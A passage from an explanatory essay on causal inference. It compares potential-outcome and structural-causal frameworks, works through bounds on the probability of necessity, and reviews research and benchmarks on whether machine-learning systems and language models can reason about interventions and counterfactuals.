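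In the graph where severity Z affects both treatment X and recovery Y, d-separation then shows that X and Y_x are independent given Z. This is the ignorability assumption that Rubin's followers otherwise have to judge directly. The graph contains only one imposed value of X at a time, so Y_0 and Y_1 never appear in it together, and it implies nothing about how they are related. These graphs can also reveal facts that are hard to see in an ordinary causal graph. Wang and colleagues use one to show that a causal graph implies an independence that Pearl had said it does not.

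Users of Pearl's models usually assume that the background factors of different variables are independent. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, object that this assumption is untestable and much stronger than most purposes require.

Wang and colleagues count how much stronger it is to assume independent background factors than to assume no unmeasured confounding when severity, treatment and recovery each have two values. A full description of a patient contains seven yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is severely ill, whether the patient would get treatment if mildly ill and if severely ill, and whether the patient would recover under each of the four combinations of severity and treatment. There are therefore 2⁷ = 128 kinds of patient, and 127 of their proportions are free to vary. Assuming no unmeasured confounding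 reduces that number to 123, while assuming independent background factors reduces it to 19.

None of the 104 extra restrictions is needed to calculate the average effect. One is that the treatment a patient would get if severely ill is independent of whether the same patient would recover if mildly ill. No experiment can test this, since it would have to make one patient both severely and mildly ill. Richardson and Robins wrote this comparison with a third author, so they are not neutral, but the count is simple arithmetic.

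Despite this dispute, the frameworks have much in common. A researcher can turn a full set of potential outcomes into a structural causal model by treating each patient's row as the background factor. With enough measured variables, potential outcomes, structural equations and causal graphs all lead to the same adjustment formula for an average effect. Wang and colleagues recommend using potential outcomes to define the question and graphs or equations to examine the assumptions.

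They part over questions that span several worlds. Suppose men and women apply for a job, and an employer hires 60% of qualified men, 20% of unqualified men, 50% of qualified women and 10% of unqualified women. Half of the women are qualified, so the employer hires 30% of them. How many would the employer hire if it treated them as men but their qualifications stayed as they are? Pearl's answer is

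Σ_m P(hired | man, m) P(m | woman) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40,

where m is the level of qualification. The gap of ten percentage points is a "natural direct effect". Calculating it requires the assumption that the qualifications a person would have as a woman are independent of whether the employer would hire that person as a man with given qualifications. Independent background factors imply this, but a single-world graph does not.

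Pearl argues that the law needs such quantities. In a 1996 discrimination case, a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Researchers can sometimes replace such a question with one an experiment can answer, for example by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This changes what the employer believes about an applicant's sex, so researchers don't have to assume what qualifications the applicant would have had as the other sex.

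### What data can establish about individual cases

Pearl's main reply to Dawid is that people cannot do without counterfactuals when they assign blame or explain an event. In a typical lawsuit, the plaintiff must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's action. Pearl calls this probability the probability of necessity, PN. Write x and y for exposure and harm, and x′ and y′ for their absence. Data from a trial together with observational data then give these bounds:

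max{0, [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)}.

For the patient who died in models A and B, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the data don't narrow the range at all. In other cases the bounds can be much narrower. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 500 choose to take a drug and 10 of them die, while 100 of the 500 who avoid it die. In a trial on the same population, 10% die with the drug and 10% without it. The drug appears to do nothing in the trial and to be protective in the observational data. Yet the lower bound is (0.11 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 1, so the drug caused every death among the people who chose it.

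If nobody took the drug, 100 of the 1,000 would die, and the people who avoid it by choice already account for all 100. So none of those who chose it would have died without it. Results like this require that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that avoiding the drug by choice has the same effect as avoiding it by assignment, although Pearl describes them as requiring no assumptions whatsoever. Someone who shares Dawid's doubts could still accept the conclusion, because it follows from a death rate of zero in one group under one action.

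Bounds can also help judge a doctor's decision not to treat. In the hypothetical drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, where doctors give the drug mostly to patients with natural resistance, 483 of every 1,000 patients go untreated and die. The drug could have saved at most 35 of these, or 7%, because 250 of every 1,000 patients would survive if everyone took it, and 215 of those already take it. Under the model's full equations, the figure is 2%.

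When only the risks with and without exposure are available, courts have relied on the excess risk ratio, [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x). If 3% of exposed people and 1% of unexposed people fall ill, the ratio is 2/3. It equals the probability of necessity if there is no confounding and the exposure never protects anyone (monotonicity). Without monotonicity, the ratio is only a lower bound, but 2/3 is still enough for the plaintiff. If the exposed risk were 1.5%, the ratio would be 1/3, and the plaintiff would lose under monotonicity. Without that assumption, the data would not settle the case.

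The same reasoning gives a partial answer about a patient who went untreated and did not recover, in the example where treatment raises recovery from 60% to 70%. Of every 1,000 patients, 60 severely ill and 80 mildly ill are in this position. The recovery rates imply that treatment would have saved between 10 and 50 of the severe cases and between 40 and 80 of the mild ones. For a patient whose severity nobody recorded, the chance that treatment would have worked is therefore between 36% and 93%. If the treatment never harms anyone, the chance is 36%, the bottom of that range. But that assumption is itself a claim about how the same patient would fare with and without treatment. A trial can refute it by finding a group that does worse with treatment, but no trial can confirm it. Doctors would have to justify it from what they know about how the treatment works.

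## Can a system trained on data alone reason about causes?

Most machine learning systems adjust the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs match recorded examples, which Pearl and others call curve fitting. Two years before Bareinboim and colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem, Pearl used the ladder to argue that curve fitting could never lead to an understanding of cause and effect.

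### The curve-fitting argument

The argument in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine-learning systems fit functions to observations.
2. Observations alone do not settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
3. So these systems cannot answer such questions.

Pearl expected the reply that modern systems do more than fit curves, because engineers also train them to do well on examples they have not seen. He answered that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, using only that data, stays on the first rung whatever the goal of its training. He thought this limit mattered less for prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals are less important. But he thought even these systems would need a causal model to cope with a changed environment,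 because a change in the associations does not reveal which mechanism has changed.

The argument's second premise is a claim about data, and the causal hierarchy theorem supports it. The argument also makes a claim about method, that fitting functions cannot produce causal knowledge, but this does not follow. In the example of the severely and mildly ill patients, a function fitted to the doctors' records predicts recovery rates of 58% with treatment and 72% without. The same function fitted to data from a large randomised trial, with nothing else changed, would predict 70% and 60%, which are the correct answers to a second-rung question.

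Pearl limited his conclusion to systems "based only on associations", and he noted that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things. His argument is sound for a system that has only data collected without intervening and no causal assumptions. Language models are a different case because they learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, much of which describes experiments and states what causes what.

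### Pearl's revisions

Pearl changed his position after trying ChatGPT. In Mackenzie's interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he described telling it about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asking whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because the other soldier would have fired. Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions no longer held, because ChatGPT was trained on text, which can contain information from the second and third rungs. He still believed that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need the same prompting again for an inoculation problem with the same structure.

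In the same interview Pearl placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". Such a system has data on interventions, but he said it could not predict the effect of an action it had never tried, or of two actions together. He is right about combinations, since two drugs might each raise recovery from 50% to 70% in trials and still be harmful together. His example, chess, is less convincing, because the rules specify what every legal move does, and a program can use them to evaluate moves it has never played.

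By 2026 Pearl put it differently, telling Peterman that language models do not violate the ladder, since they summarise causal knowledge that people have already worked out. A model that answers a question about smoking was trained on doctors' conclusions and did not have to derive them from patient records. This account is more accurate than his 2023 statement, because the ladder restricts what can be inferred from observations of smoking and cancer, and a sentence stating that smoking causes cancer is already a causal claim.

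However, reading such claims is not enough to calculate an effect, because the back-door formula also needs numbers, such as the share of patients who are severely ill. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers with ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime, and found that the models gave poor estimates of these statistics. A user can get around this by supplying the data.

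Pearl proposed a test to Peterman in which a system would receive raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and run some experiments, to see whether it could work as an automated scientist. He believes that today's language models would fail without access to articles from the Internet. But he sees no obstacle to reaching general intelligence by combining them with his calculi for interventions and counterfactuals. The language models would contribute their skill at estimating the properties of a distribution from a limited sample, which he considers a hard problem on the ladder's first rung.

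In this test, "without access" could mean either that the system cannot look anything up or that it never learned from human text. A language model can attempt only the first, easier version, which researchers can approximate by inventing a causal system that no article describes.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that an agent which makes good decisions after a wide enough range of interventions on its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

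The treatment example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent has to predict whether an unseen patient will recover. It knows that with probability q someone will treat the patient, and that otherwise something will make recovery impossible. Treatment gives a recovery rate of 70%, so the agent should predict recovery only if 0.70q is more than 0.5, or q is above 0.714. Anyone who sees the agent's prediction switch at that point can recover the 70% rate by dividing 0.5 by 0.714. If, with probability q, someone withholds treatment instead of giving it, the switch comes at 0.833, which gives a recovery rate of 60%. An agent that relied on the doctors' records would use rates of 58% with treatment and 72% without, switch at 0.862 and 0.694, and make avoidable mistakes.

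Richens and Everitt use switching points like these to recover the causal graph of all variables that affect the agent's performance, along with its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak arrows.

The proof's conditions are demanding. The agent must perform well after interventions on any of the environment's variables, and after random mixtures of these interventions, when it is told which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent's own decision must not affect the environment, which excludes most robots and game-playing systems, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to cover such cases. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, there are exceptions of measure zero.

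The theorem supports Pearl's view that adapting to new conditions requires causal knowledge. It also weakens the claim about method, because it holds for any kind of agent, including a neural network whose designers never gave it a causal graph. "Learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct one. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, which is Pearl's second premise.

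Passive training can at least teach a system how to experiment. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate records of experts who experimented and then used their findings to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered causal links that had never appeared in their training data. This is compatible with the ladder, because the records included the results of the experts' interventions, and the agents gathered experimental data of their own.

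Another approach, used by Do-PFN and CausalPFN (both from 2025), is to train a network on simulated causal models. Each training example pairs data from a simulated model with the true effect of an action in that model. The network can then estimate an effect from real observational data without anyone drawing a graph, but the causal assumptions a graph would have supplied now come from the simulator. For example, the two models of smoking described earlier produce identical data, but in one smoking raises the risk of cancer by 28 percentage points, and in the other a gene explains the whole difference and smoking has no effect. If three quarters of the simulated models that fit such data are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, a network trained to minimise squared error will estimate an effect of 0.75 × 28 = 21 points. More data on real smokers would not correct this estimate,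 because both models fit the data equally well.

### Exam questions about causes

Most tests of causal reasoning in language models supply the causal graph and ask for a conclusion. The best known is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its program generates a causal model, calculates the answer to a yes-or-no question about it, and writes the question as a short story. The questions cover all three rungs, and some use nonsense words so that a language model cannot rely on remembered facts.

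Language models' scores on causal reasoning questions have risen quickly. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 answered 70% of the questions correctly in 2023, and 62% of those about counterfactuals. Qwen3-32B, a later model that reasons step by step before answering, reached 84% overall and 72% on counterfactuals. On a newly generated set of 9,866 questions, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) measured 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 95% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

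Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores measure causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, the presence of words like "increase", and the first two probabilities mentioned. It scored 87%. A solver can answer many questions about average effects just by comparing those two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. Four small open models that started between 52% and 64% all passed 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder examples. Since CLadder is public, commercial models may have learned the same patterns, but their makers do not publish the training data needed to confirm this.

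The researchers also removed the background and the description of the graph from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, they expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong.

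The sensitivity to a single word is hard to reconcile with sound reasoning. The other deletions are weaker evidence against it, because a careful reader could often guess the missing graph from the remaining probabilities, and could guess the direction of a familiar effect without any numbers.

To test models outside CLadder, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The commercial models they tested were all from OpenAI, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The researchers asked for one-word answers, and ran only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without reasoning. The result does not cover Claude, Gemini or any later OpenAI model. The table compares CounterBench with CLadder, including CLadder's "deterministic" counterfactuals, where fixed rules decide the outcome, as in the firing squad example.

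| | CLadder, all questions | CLadder, deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |

The middle column counts against Clarke and colleagues' preferred explanation. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest does no better than guessing, while both language models exceed 93% when they reason. The models may have learned subtler patterns, but the forest's shortcuts cannot explain their scores. CounterBench is also flawed, because a random forest with no understanding of causes gets 79% on it. A high CLadder score is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons about causes, but the failure on CounterBench does not establish that these models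 cannot.

Questions with numerical answers are harder to guess. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a fairly small language model on 3,500 questions generated from simulated causal models. The questions covered average effects, natural direct effects, the probability of necessity and four other quantities, with answers to four decimal places. The model's accuracy on the CaLM benchmark rose from 27% to 93.5%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's o3. When the researchers reworded the questions, models trained with the two best methods still averaged 86%. Clarke and colleagues object that the study does not rule out shortcuts, but a shortcut would have to produce the right number as well as the right direction. The result is evidence that a fitted function can do upper-rung calculations when the question supplies the graph and the probabilities.

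### Choosing experiments

Pearl's test requires a system to find the causal structure for itself. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a machine and four objects. Certain objects, called "nexioms", turned the machine on. Under the easier rule, any one nexiom was enough, while the harder rule required all of them. Participants chose which objects to place on the machine, watched what happened, and stopped when they were ready to name the nexioms and the rule. Four objects and two rules give 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations.

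The harder rule takes more tests because a success is ambiguous. If the machine lights up with objects A and B on it, the cause might be A alone, B alone, or both together. The table shows how often each group got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
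| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that strong models scored below the "top" humans on the harder rule, but they define that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it.

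Other adults watched the tests that the first group had chosen. Under the harder rule, these observers identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the people who had chosen the tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the data alone did not determine how much people learned.

The nexiom machine is simple and deterministic. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. A program invents a structural causal model linking the properties of a crystal, such as temperature and radiation, to its resonance frequency. An agent receives some earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another that follows the same equations. It must also state the graph and the equation for the frequency. Because the program invents a new model each time, the agent cannot have read the answer anywhere.

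With six variables and only observational data, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but its graphs scored only 0.47, where 1 means that it found every arrow and added no false ones. When it could also run experiments, its graph score rose to 0.80, while its correct predictions fell to 80%. One would expect this pattern from the ladder, since associations are enough for good predictions, but different graphs can fit the same observations. The low first score may therefore reflect the limits of the data as much as the limits of the model.

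The models did worse on larger problems. With seven variables, GPT-5.2 predicted 64% of the frequencies correctly. It was the best of the four models tested, ahead of GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which this test did not include.

Many of the failures had little to do with a shortage of data. In the four- and five-variable problems, agents left about half of their permitted experiments unused, and the agents that failed often settled on equations that contradicted measurements they had already made. When Yang and colleagues added one step in which GPT-5-mini checked its hypothesis against its own data, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%.
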